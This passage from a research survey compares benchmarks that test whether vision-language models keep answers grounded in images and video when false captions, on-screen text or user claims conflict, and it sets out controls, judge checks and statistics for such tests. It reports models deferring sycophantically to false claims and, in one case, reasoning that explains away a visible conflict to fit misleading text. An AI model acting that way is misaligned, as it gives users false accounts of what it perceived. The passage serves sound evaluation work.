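| InternVL3-8B | 76.0% | 26% | 77% | 59% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.5% | 93% | 98% | 95% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73.0% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.0% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

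Molmo2-8B was best at identifying the order of the actions, yet it accepted 87% of false claims even when its frames showed both actions. It gives the text too much weight, which a better frame sampler wouldn't fix. Sampling matters far more for InternVL3-8B, whose trap avoidance would be 74% if the frames always caught the actions and 41% if they always missed them. Qwen3-VL-8B couldn't identify the order even from the right frames, so we can't infer much from its 97% score about how it weighs evidence.

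The last column needs only one figure per model because the twins look identical when the frames miss both actions, so a model must accept true and false claims equally often. The design forces the same result when the researchers replace the two action frames with background. Replacing the same number of other frames was a more informative control. The five models that could read the order stayed about as accurate as before, so losing frames hurt their accuracy only when those frames showed the actions.

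Cao and colleagues summarize each model by subtracting its acceptance rate for false claims from its rate for true ones. InternVL3-8B has by far the largest gap, 0.51, which they interpret as a sign that it treats the claim as evidence. But its accuracy was 77% with a true claim, 74% with a false one and 76% with none, so the claim hardly affected its accuracy. Because a model that ignored every claim would have a similar gap, this measure doesn't fully answer the stubbornness objection. InternVL3-8B doesn't ignore every kind of claim, though, since a milder wording reduced its gap to 0.29.

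Adding frames doesn't always improve fidelity. When the researchers used longer videos with more frames at the same spacing, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's clean fidelity fell from about 76% with 16 frames to 53% with 24. Both actions were still in view but made up a smaller share of the frames. The model also tended to infer the order of the actions from the position of a single visible one, so it could give a confident wrong answer when the frames showed only the later action.

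The researchers propose a reversal test that never uses the user's claim and instead asks the model about the order of events with the frames running forward, then backward. The answer should flip if the model is reading the order and stay the same if it is relying on habit. When the difference is too small, the system samples again and eventually abstains. The five models that could read the order answered only 47% to 85% of the videos under this test, but were right on 92% to 100% of those. InternVL3.5-8B was right on about 63% of all videos, compared with 65% when it always answered from 32 frames, so the test mainly replaces wrong answers with abstentions.

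### False claims on the screen

Creators often add text describing what a video shows. *VisualTrust* tests whether models rely on such text, using 5,063 cases built from 2,811 videos. Each case has three versions of the same video, with no claim, an accurate claim or a misleading claim. The two claims have the same design and timing and differ in a single fact. In one video, a man in green moves a shellfish onto a grill with tongs, but the misleading claim says that a woman in white does it.

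The researchers fixed the right answer and the trap answer before writing the claims. They also reworded or removed questions that the on-screen text could legitimately answer. For example, "What is the price?" might refer to the added text, but "the price on the shelf tag" can't.

The table shows six of the eleven models. A flip occurs when a model answers correctly without a claim but gives the trap answer with the misleading claim. The last column covers all cases, including those the model first got wrong.

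| Model | Accuracy, no claim | Accuracy, accurate claim | Accuracy, misleading claim | Flips to trap answer | Trap answers, misleading claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 90.9% | 96.8% | 70.9% | 23.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 92.5% | 98.0% | 68.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.1% | 99.4% | 50.9% | 45.6% | 48.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4% | 99.2% | 49.7% | 46.8% | 49.5% |
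| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.1% | 98.7% | 47.1% | 47.5% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.6% | 97.2% | 38.2% | 52.7% | 59.9% |
| Average of all eleven | 90.1% | 98.5% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 47.0% |

The models gave the trap answer in only 6.4% of cases on average without a claim, but in 47.0% with a misleading claim. Of the answers that were right without a claim, 56.6% stayed right (retention) and just 0.6% changed to an error other than the trap answer. Average trap avoidance, 53.0%, was therefore almost the same as accuracy under misleading claims.

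The flip rate varied with the kind of fact. It was 72.1% for whether an event happened or succeeded, 64.6% for comparisons and 57.5% for causes, but only about 21% for numbers and written text and 7.7% for the subject of the whole video. It was 26.2% for order, time and frequency, so evidence spread over time isn't always the easiest to override. A benchmark with more questions about outcomes would make the same models look less resilient.

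Frame sampling complicates the comparison between models because each one used its developer's recommended settings. The sampled frames could miss the event or the claim, and missing the claim would make a model look resilient to text it never saw. The accurate claims partly check for this. They removed about three-quarters of Gemini-3.5-Flash's errors and nearly two-thirds of Gemini-3.1-Pro's, so both models evidently saw many of the claims. But they removed 88% of Seed 2.1 Pro's errors, so missed claims may still explain a little of the Gemini models' advantage.

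The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of overriding. In the shellfish case, Qwen3.5-Plus first described the man lifting the shellfish, then revised its account so that the woman took the tongs. In another case, it read 07:05 on an alarm clock, but the added text gave the time as 07:04. It decided the alarm must have been set for 07:04 and was still ringing a minute later. In 86% of the flipped answers whose reasoning acknowledged a conflict, the model explained the conflict away like this.

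#### What DEAR recovers

If hiding the false text restores the right answer, the video must have contained enough evidence all along. DEAR, a method from the same paper, does this without retraining the model:

1. The model looks for conflicting accounts of the relevant fact, without seeing the answer options.
2. If it reports a conflict, a second call decides which content to withhold, and software masks that part of the video or removes the sound.
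3. A fresh call answers the question from the edited video, with no record of the conflict or of earlier answers.

If the model reports no conflict, the answering call receives the original video. The method doesn't treat text as wrong by default, since a question may be about the text itself. The researchers tested it on 500 videos.

| Model | No claim, ordinary answer | Misleading claim, ordinary answer | Misleading claim, after self-review | Misleading claim, DEAR | Trap answers, ordinary | Trap answers, DEAR |
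|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 89.4% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 85.2% | 47.6% | 11.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 91.0% | 47.2% | 50.4% | 82.4% | 50.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 92.2% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 81.8% | 34.4% | 12.8% |

DEAR recovered about 90% of the accuracy lost to misleading claims for Qwen3.5-Plus, 80% for Seed 2.1 Pro and 63% for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Accuracy stayed at about 98% when the claims were accurate, so the method didn't work by rejecting all text. Qwen3.5-Plus scored only 52.4% when the researchers kept the check but left the false text visible, and 76.4% when they masked the text but included the conflict report in the answering call. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the text overriding evidence the model had seen, rather than from the model failing to see it.

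#### Text on every frame

*When Text Hijacks Vision* overlays false text on every frame. A frame sampler can miss the event but not the text, so any sampling failure favors the text. The paper's benchmark, VisualTextTrap, has 6,057 samples. Its main score, the Hallucination Resistance Rate, is the same as conflict fidelity despite its name.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | Video-MME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
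| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with added modules | 77.1% | 42.6% | 52.7% |

The columns are the three collections that supplied the videos. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored well below that on TemporalBench, at 12.1%, which suggests the text pushed it toward wrong answers.

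The last row shows the paper's own remedy, which adds trained modules that compare the on-screen text with the scene and leaves the original image encoder and language model unchanged. The large gains suggest that much of the evidence was available but overridden. The remedy's training videos also came from LLaVA-Video, which may explain part of the gain in that column.

False text can override a densely sampled video too. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled five frames per second from 100 clips that averaged under 8 seconds. They inserted a false detail into the reasoning of five open models and let each model continue. Depending on the model and the type of detail, 50% to 93% of the continuations accepted the error or invented support for it. At most 7% explicitly corrected it. Continuations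 that stayed true to the video usually did not mention the false detail.

### User claims and familiar routines

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* evaluates 12 models with five tests, called probes. The table compares human scores, which come from smaller samples, with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Probe | What the test requires | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
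|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | Naming a pan, tilt or zoom from six options | 98% | 24.3% |
| Cross-frame integration | Keeping a right answer when each frame shows only strips of the scene | 97% | 11% |
| Video sycophancy | Rejecting a false claim by a self-described expert | 89.6% | 78.9% |
| Language-only shortcuts | Reporting the order shown when a familiar procedure is out of order | 94.9% | 69.1% |
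| Temporal expectation bias | Detecting shuffled frames, cuts and mixed scenes | 97% | 30.6% |

These probes suggest a third possibility between unseen and overridden evidence, in which the frames contain a fact that the model never extracts. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the camera's motion with only 39.3% accuracy at the image encoder (chance was 25%) and did no better later in the model. They distinguished forward from reversed video with 73.1% accuracy at the encoder but only 53.0% near the end of the language model (chance was 50%). The model seems never to have extracted the camera's motion clearly, whereas it extracted the direction of time and then lost it.

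Frame sampling can't fully explain the cross-frame result either. The researchers cut a picture into four quarters and showed them either as four successive frames or together in a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 40% with the successive frames and 76% with the grid, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's was 6% and 54%. The models had trouble combining the same evidence when it was spread across time.

#### Base and instruction-tuned models

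The sycophancy probe has 2,232 questions about 186 videos. Models must agree or disagree with each claim, so random answers would score 50%. Of the 11 models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher. GPT-5-nano rejected 48.1% of the false claims, Qwen3-VL-235B 41.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 29.9%.

The researchers also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow users' requests.

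| Model | False claims rejected, base | False claims rejected, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.8% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 32.4% | 25.7% |

False claims also reduced these models' attention to the video, and the average drop was about three times as large in the instruction-tuned models. This fits the theory that instruction tuning encourages deference, but attention measurements don't establish cause. The instruction-tuned versions did slightly better on the temporal expectation probe, so the tuning doesn't seem to weaken visual grounding in general.

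A more serious limitation is that every claim in the main sycophancy test is false. A model that agreed 70% of the time without watching the video would score 30%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper acknowledges that, without matching true claims, the test can't distinguish deference to the user from a habit of agreeing. The base models may just have a weaker habit of agreeing.

#### When the prompt suggests the order

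The language-only probe uses procedures with a predictable order, such as cutting, cooking and serving. It keeps the prompt the same but reorders the video or replaces it with black frames or an unrelated video. A model shown black frames should abstain.

| Model | Reordered video | Black frames | Unrelated video | Errors that gave the usual procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.9% | 100% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
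| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 9.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 56.8% | 27.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 14.9% | 19.2% | 69.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better than GPT-5-nano at reading a reordered video but far worse at recognizing when it had nothing to read. Because the last column counts only errors, it makes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B look similar. If the three conditions were the same size, the usual procedure would make up about 34% of all answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58% from Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

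With some prompts, the video barely affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output. The researchers measured how much the model's predicted next words changed when they replaced the real video with random noise. The difference was 1.98 with a neutral prompt and 0.10 with a prompt that suggested an answer, where 0 means no change.

#### VISE and the choice of videos

*Flattery in Motion* (Zhou, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests seven kinds of user pressure with VISE, a benchmark of 367 videos and 6,367 questions. Its Misleading Susceptibility Score (one minus retention) averaged 13.88% for GPT-4o mini, 37.97% for Gemini-1.5-Pro and 52.11% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. On a subset with labeled question types, the average was 22.54% for questions about what happens next and 9.55% for questions about location.

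These rates don't describe ordinary videos, because the researchers chose videos on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B both yielded to false claims and resisted true corrections. That choice probably also exaggerates the difference between this model (44.92%) and the 72-billion-parameter version (15.26%). Selection with a second model, from another family, picked out 87.8% of the same videos, so the items aren't difficult for just one model.

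VISE also shows why remedies should be judged by more than one score. Limiting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to three relevant frames lowered its susceptibility from 44.92% to 30.39%. But the measure covers only answers that were right at first, so susceptibility could fall even if the model gave fewer right answers with three frames. Another remedy, which alters a model's internal activity, reduced LLaVA-OneVision-7B's susceptibility to zero for five kinds of pressure. The main evaluation doesn't measure how often models accept true corrections, so the altered model might be resisting those too.

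### Answers that should change

Testers can reverse a video, which they can't do with a single photograph. If a clip shows someone sitting down and then opening a box, reversing it should change the answer to "What happened first?" *INFACT* therefore reports two measures, both based on questions a model first answers correctly. The Resist Rate is the share of those answers that stay correct when the video is blurred or noisy, or has unreliable captions. The Temporal Sensitivity Score covers only questions that depend on order, and is the share of those answers that change when the frames are shuffled or reversed.

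A model that never changes its answer has a Resist Rate of 100% and a Temporal Sensitivity Score of 0%. A model that picks at random among four options would have a Resist Rate of about 25% and a Temporal Sensitivity Score of about 75%. A model that follows the video should do well on both.

The table shows five of the 14 models. "Video" questions can be answered from the footage alone, while "knowledge" questions also require facts about the world.

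| Model | Clean accuracy, video | Resist Rate with captions, video | Temporal Sensitivity, video | Temporal Sensitivity, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.4% | 91.4% | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 82.3% | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.6% | 72.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% | 71.8% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| PLLaVA-13B | 45.8% | 67.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Eight of the 14 models never changed a right answer to the order-sensitive knowledge questions. These questions ask whether the steps of a procedure are in a logical order, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score zero. The benchmark also includes procedures whose steps are already out of order. The right answer for these is still "incorrect" after the video is shuffled, so if the score covers them, models lose points for keeping the right answer.

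*INFACT* also averages the two measures, giving resistance twice the weight of sensitivity. A model that never changed its answer would score (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.667, higher than all 12 open models on both kinds of questions. The average therefore rewards never changing an answer, which the sensitivity measure was designed to expose.

Four in five of the added captions are irrelevant rather than misleading, so the caption figure only partly measures resilience to false text. People also struggled with some of the misleading captions. They judged 94.0% of the videos with misleading captions still answerable and gave the original answer on 94.5% of the answerable ones, or about 89% overall.

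#### Clean accuracy and resistance

In *VisualTrust*, the correlation between clean accuracy and resistance to flipping is only about 0.32. *INFACT* reports a correlation of 0.978 between clean accuracy and its average reliability score, which seems to contradict the case for separate scores. For its video questions, however, the correlation between clean accuracy and the Resist Rate with captions, calculated from the published figures, is 0.89, or 0.64 without the two commercial models.

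The range of models tested may explain much of the difference. Clean accuracy runs from 43% to 78% on the *INFACT* video questions and from 79% to 93% in *VisualTrust*. Very weak models may misread more videos and yield more often, even though clean accuracy is a poor predictor of resistance among models that read well. All the models in these video studies are weaker than the strongest models of December 2026.

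### Controls for a video score

A video test needs the clean and image-removal controls that photographs need, along with several that deal with time.

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use the same frames in every condition, and report their number and spacing | Mistaking a change in sampling for an effect of the text |
| Check that the frames show the relevant event | Counting unseen evidence as overridden evidence |
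| Check that the frames show any on-screen text | Counting unseen text as resilience |
| Remove the event's frames and, separately, the same number of other frames | Blaming a missing event for harm that any lost frame would cause |
| Include matching true claims | Mistaking a habit of agreeing, or disagreeing, for a response to the video |
| Test with a single frame | Crediting a model with reading motion that one frame gives away |
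| Include a version of the video with a different right answer | Rewarding a model that never changes its answer |
| Shuffle videos whose answer doesn't depend on order | Mistaking general instability for sensitivity to order |

If a version has a different right answer, scorers should know that answer, as they do for the twins made by Cao and colleagues. Otherwise, a model gets credit for any change, even to another wrong answer. The instability check matters because, in *INFACT*, InternVL3-8B changed 6% of its right answers on questions that didn't depend on order, compared with 14% on those that did.

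Commercial services don't always let testers choose the frames. When a service doesn't, testers can send selected frames as separate images, if the service allows it, or use events that last longer than the largest likely gap between frames. They can also repeat part of the test with more frames. In a check on 500 *INFACT* videos, clean accuracy leveled off at about 16 frames, and resistance changed only modestly between 8 and 32 frames, so sampling probably wasn't the main cause of failure in that check.

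## How wording and grading change the scores

Testers can change both scores by rewording the text, the question or the instructions, or by grading the answers differently, even when the images or frames stay the same. Fidelity and resilience therefore depend on the test as well as the model. In an extreme example from Lai and Huang's benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on images that defy common sense when Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false text. It scored 68.0% on a subset of 100 images for which GPT-4o had rewritten the text.

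### The same images with different texts

The benchmark has 998 cases, half with abnormal images and half with ordinary photographs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and a visual truth for each, along with true, false and irrelevant sentences. One abnormal image shows ice cream in a microwave, and its false text describes leftovers, which people would expect to find there. The ordinary photographs show what people would expect, so false text contradicts both the image and the expectation. This design lets the researchers vary the text independently of the image and the expectation.

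The false text also came in milder versions. Weak versions use hedged wording ("The scene resembles a woman holding balloons"), while medium ones state the claim with little detail. The table shows accuracy on the abnormal images. All six models are weaker than the strongest models of December 2026.

| Model | No text | Weak false text | Medium false text | Original false text | True text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
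| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 39.1% | 48.3% | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 66.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 34.7% | 41.3% | 41.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 39.3% | 44.6% | 52.3% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 49.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 73.9% | 71.3% | 77.8% | 60.1% |

GPT-5.1 did best with the medium text and worst with the original text. The original is more detailed and usually states directly what the image shows, so the experiment can't show which property hurt performance. On ordinary photographs, GPT-5.1's accuracy barely changed with weak or medium text but fell from 64.0% to 39.1% with the original.

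The other five models were more accurate with the original false text than with either no text or true text. True text also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Thinking by 8.4 to 13.6 points compared with no text. These results would be strange if the test measured only vision.

The wording of the questions may explain much of this. Many ask what is usual, such as "What food is usually heated in a microwave?" "Leftovers" is a sensible answer to that question but scores zero. The wording could also account for some of the low scores without text. *Believing Is Seeing* drew on the same image collection but gave models statements to complete. With no added text, eleven small open models favored the image's answer over the expected one in 64% to 82% of conflicts. These percentages aren't equivalent to the other scores because the method compares only two candidate answers,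 but small open models are unlikely to see these images much better than GPT-5.1 does.

The instructions also differed, because only prompts with text told the model to prioritize the image if the two conflicted. That instruction directs the model to the image when the text is false, but leaves it free to answer the general question when the text is true. Lai and Huang suggest instead that some models treat text as authoritative before they have determined what the image shows. Asking about "this image" in every question would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers also didn't have people separately check that the true sentences were accurate.

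In experiments by Le and colleagues on six small open models, accurate text helped. False text that described a particular wrong option lowered accuracy by as much as 53.1%, but false text that contradicted the image without favoring an option usually did much less harm.

### Describing the image before reading the text

To find out when the text affects the answer, Lai and Huang split the task into two calls:

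1. The "witness" sees the image and the question but not the added text. It writes a description and rates its own confidence.
2. The "arbiter" receives the question, the description and the added text, but not the image, and gives the final answer. Its instructions are to trust a confident description over the text and to answer for this image rather than for what is typical.

The method is called System-2 Visual Arbitration. In one variant the witness also receives the text, and in another the judge grades the description as if it were the answer. All the figures below are for abnormal images with the original false text.

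| Model | One call with image and text | Description only | Two calls, witness sees text | Two calls, witness doesn't see text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

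GPT-5.1 gained about 56 points from the two-call procedure even when the witness was given the text, and another 20.5 points when the text was withheld from the witness. So the text seems to affect both how GPT-5.1 describes the image and how it chooses an answer, with the larger effect on the choice. Withholding the text added only 3.5 to 8.2 points for four of the other models, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's score by about 5 points.

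The 20.5 points may overstate the effect of seeing the text, because the prompt for that witness also suggested using the text to identify objects. The larger gain is harder to interpret because the arbiter was told to ignore what is typical. That instruction corrects the ambiguity in the questions, so it should help even when nothing conflicts. It apparently did, since the full method raised GPT-5.1's accuracy with true text from 17.8% to 79.4%.

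Changing the instructions worked nearly as well as the second call. When GPT-5.1 had to list the visual evidence and the text's claims separately before answering, it scored 73.5% in a single call, even with the false text present throughout. It could evidently read most of these images, so its 7.9% score is a poor measure of its vision.

### A different author for the text

GPT-4o's rewritten text had a substantial effect, given the rise from 7.9% to 68.0%, but it may not explain the whole rise. The description-only scores also rose on the 100-image subset, from 49.7% to 61.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 32.5% to 59.0% for Kimi K2.5. The rewriting can't have caused those increases, because the witness never saw the text. The subset may contain easier images, or the questions may have changed too, since the paper lists only the images and the visual-truth labels as fixed. Scores with the original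 text on the same 100 images would show how much of the rise came from the rewriting.

The new text also changed which method worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Both had done better with the two-call method on the main set, but on the subset with the new text they did better with everything in one call, by 4 and 16 points respectively. Of the other two models tested on the subset, Qwen3-VL Instruct also did better with one call, by 16 points, and GPT-5.1 still did better with two (85.0% versus 68.0%).

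### Persuasive wording

*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* more directly tests how the style of a false claim affects models. To build its benchmark, ConText-VQA, the researchers started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven models answered correctly. For each question, they chose a tempting wrong option as the trap answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote arguments for it in four styles. The "repetition" arguments just restate the claim, the "logical" ones misread visual details to build a case, the "credibility" ones claim expertise, and the "emotional" ones use evocative language.

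Every model starts at 100%, so the accuracies below are also retention rates. They are for a single persuasive message.

| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
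| Average of all eleven | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% |

GPT-4o ranked ninth of eleven models under repetition but second under logical arguments, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from first under repetition to seventh under logical arguments. A benchmark that used only one style would give a misleading ranking, and averaging across styles would hide the reversal.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o still answered 97.8% and 99.2% of the questions correctly when the prompts contained neutral paragraphs of the same length, so the extra length didn't cause the drop in accuracy. Further rounds of persuasion lowered accuracy less than the first, with the average falling from about 52% after one round to about 41% after four.

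The paper concludes that strong initial ability doesn't guarantee resilience. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, scored 86.7% on the original 2,000 questions but only 18.3% on the selected ones after four rounds. Across the eleven models, however, the two scores tended to rise together in this test, with a correlation of about 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, also wrote the arguments, and the design can't show whether familiarity with its own style helped.

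The ranking of newer models also changes with the wording, at least in tests without images. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models' moral judgments with two kinds of message, one stating the opposite view and the other questioning the answer without proposing an alternative. The rankings of ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed well across messages of the same kind (average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88) but not between the two kinds (−0.01).

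Testers can check whether a conclusion depends on one especially strong wording by recalculating the result without it. *MC-CXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, did this for the finding that misleading text steers models toward a specific wrong answer more than misleading images do. The finding held without the strongest wording, a rewritten preliminary medical note, though the difference among answers that changed fell from 57.0 to 47.7 percentage points.

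### How judges score the answers

Software can grade multiple-choice answers by matching letters, but open answers usually need a language model as judge. The two formats gave quite different results in *V-FAT*. Lai and Huang used GPT-4o mini for two separate judgments. To judge correctness, it received the question, the answer, the visual truth, the added text and a label for the type of text. To judge text-following, it received the question, the answer and the text, but not the visual truth, and decided whether the answer agreed with the text's main claim.

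An answer can be judged to follow false text and still get credit for correctness. With false text, 54.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers followed the text, but only 37.5% both followed it and scored zero for correctness. The other 16.5% apparently repeated a false claim but received full or half credit. Some of these answers may have included both the false claim and the correct one, and a judge may have been wrong about others. Claude's trap avoidance is 46.0% if every answer that followed the text counts as a trap answer, or 62.5% if only those that also scored zero count.

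The correctness judge gives half credit to a model that refuses or is unsure because it can't see the evidence clearly. A model that responded this way to every question would score 50%. Four of the six models scored lower than that without added text.

#### What the judge should see

A judge that sees the false text might accept it as evidence, or might penalize any answer that resembles it because the text is labeled false. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested a similar problem with text-only questions. Six judges rated the same answers with and without seeing other people's claims about the question. Correct claims raised one judge's ratings and wrong claims lowered them, while four others shifted the opposite way. Judges also need the reference answer. Four of them gave high ratings to 73.3% of known-correct answers without it and 97.5% with it.

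This suggests that the correctness judge in a conflict test should see the visual truth but not the false text. Lai and Huang checked the effect by having a judge regrade 1,799 answers without the text or its label. The new grades matched the originals on 92.5% of answers given with true or irrelevant text, but on 85.7% of those given with false text, the condition that matters most for resilience. The average score changed by 0.8 points, so most of the disagreements canceled out. But that average covers every model and kind of text, so one model's score with false text could have changed more.

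A judge's own beliefs can also interfere with grading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by them. On one set of science questions, random replacements lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. With abnormal images, a judge might similarly reject the correct answer "ice cream" because people don't usually microwave it. Adding judges may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority votes add little when judges make the same mistakes.

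#### Checking the judge against people

On 200 of GPT-5.1's answers to false text, human labels matched the judge's 99.5% of the time. Nearly all of these answers were wrong, so a judge that marked everything wrong would also have had high agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given the raw agreement of 99.5%, the published kappa of 0.960 implies a chance agreement of about 87.5%, since (0.995 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875) = 0.96. The judge's accuracy in this condition was therefore not only a result of most answers being wrong.

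One of the researchers also reviewed 719 judgments across models and conditions and accepted 718. The reviewer could see the judge's label, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a text-only study, used a more independent check in which four annotators labeled 48 responses without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge's kappa with their majority was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.63 between pairs of annotators.

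None of this validates the visual truth labels. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, and Lai and Huang didn't have people check them independently against the images.

### Paired comparisons and confidence intervals

When two methods or models answer the same items, testers should compare them item by item, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose that switching methods makes b wrong answers right and c right answers wrong, out of N items. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

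SE = √{[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / N}

Compared with grading GPT-5.1's description directly, the full two-call method improved 185 of 499 answers and worsened 13. If each improvement counts as +1 and each worsening as −1, the average gain is 172/499, or 34.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4. Two standard errors either way gives roughly the published 95% interval of 29.9 to 39.1 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would widen the margin of error from about 4.6 to 5.4 points, because it ignores that some images are easy or hard for both methods.

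Lai and Huang obtained their interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples of the items, with replacement, and recalculating the difference for each one. If a test uses several texts or repeated runs for each image, each draw should take an image with all its answers. Answers about one image tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent makes the result look too certain. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, standard errors that account for repeated runs can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

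GPT-5.1 scored 7.9%, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 10.3%, but it scored 68.0% on the rewritten subset. The interval covers only how the score might vary with other images of the same kind, given the same question style, author and judge. For the interval to cover wording as well, testers need several independently written texts for each image.

#### Different items for each model

Retention is harder to compare than accuracy because each model has its own set of initially correct answers. On the abnormal images, Claude Sonnet 4.5's image-only score of 8.6% means at most 43 fully correct answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56.3% means at most 281. A retention rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 points for Claude and 3 for Gemini, and the images in the two sets might differ in difficulty. Retention cannot be estimated here by dividing conflict accuracy by clean accuracy, because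 that would give Claude a rate of 52.3/8.6, or 608%.

ConText-VQA makes scores comparable across models by using only questions that every model answered correctly. But this removes the harder questions, and adding one weak model to the study could shrink the set and change every model's score. *Believing Is Seeing* instead keeps, for each model, the conflicts where that model gives the expected answer without an image, which leaves 391 to 425 conflicts depending on the model.

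Choosing items by a single clean run also favors lucky answers, some of which a model would lose in a second run even without false text. In their text-only study, Huang and Zhang sometimes put a model's own less common answer into the conversation. A fairly confident opposing opinion then raised the rate of returning to the usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points in nine of ten models, and the wording made little difference. A benchmark could count many such returns as sycophancy. Testers can repeat the clean condition to measure how often answers change without false text, and compare that baseline with retention under false text.

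### Reporting checklist

A published result should include:

- the full prompt for each condition, including any instruction to prefer the image
- who or what wrote the false text, with separate scores for each style and author
- what the judge saw, and how it graded uncertain and mixed answers
- human checks of the visual truth, and of the judge by people who couldn't see its verdicts
- paired differences with confidence intervals that keep answers about the same image together
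- the number of items behind each retention rate, and retention on the items all models answered correctly
- the share of correct answers that survive a repeated clean run
- the exact model versions, settings and test dates
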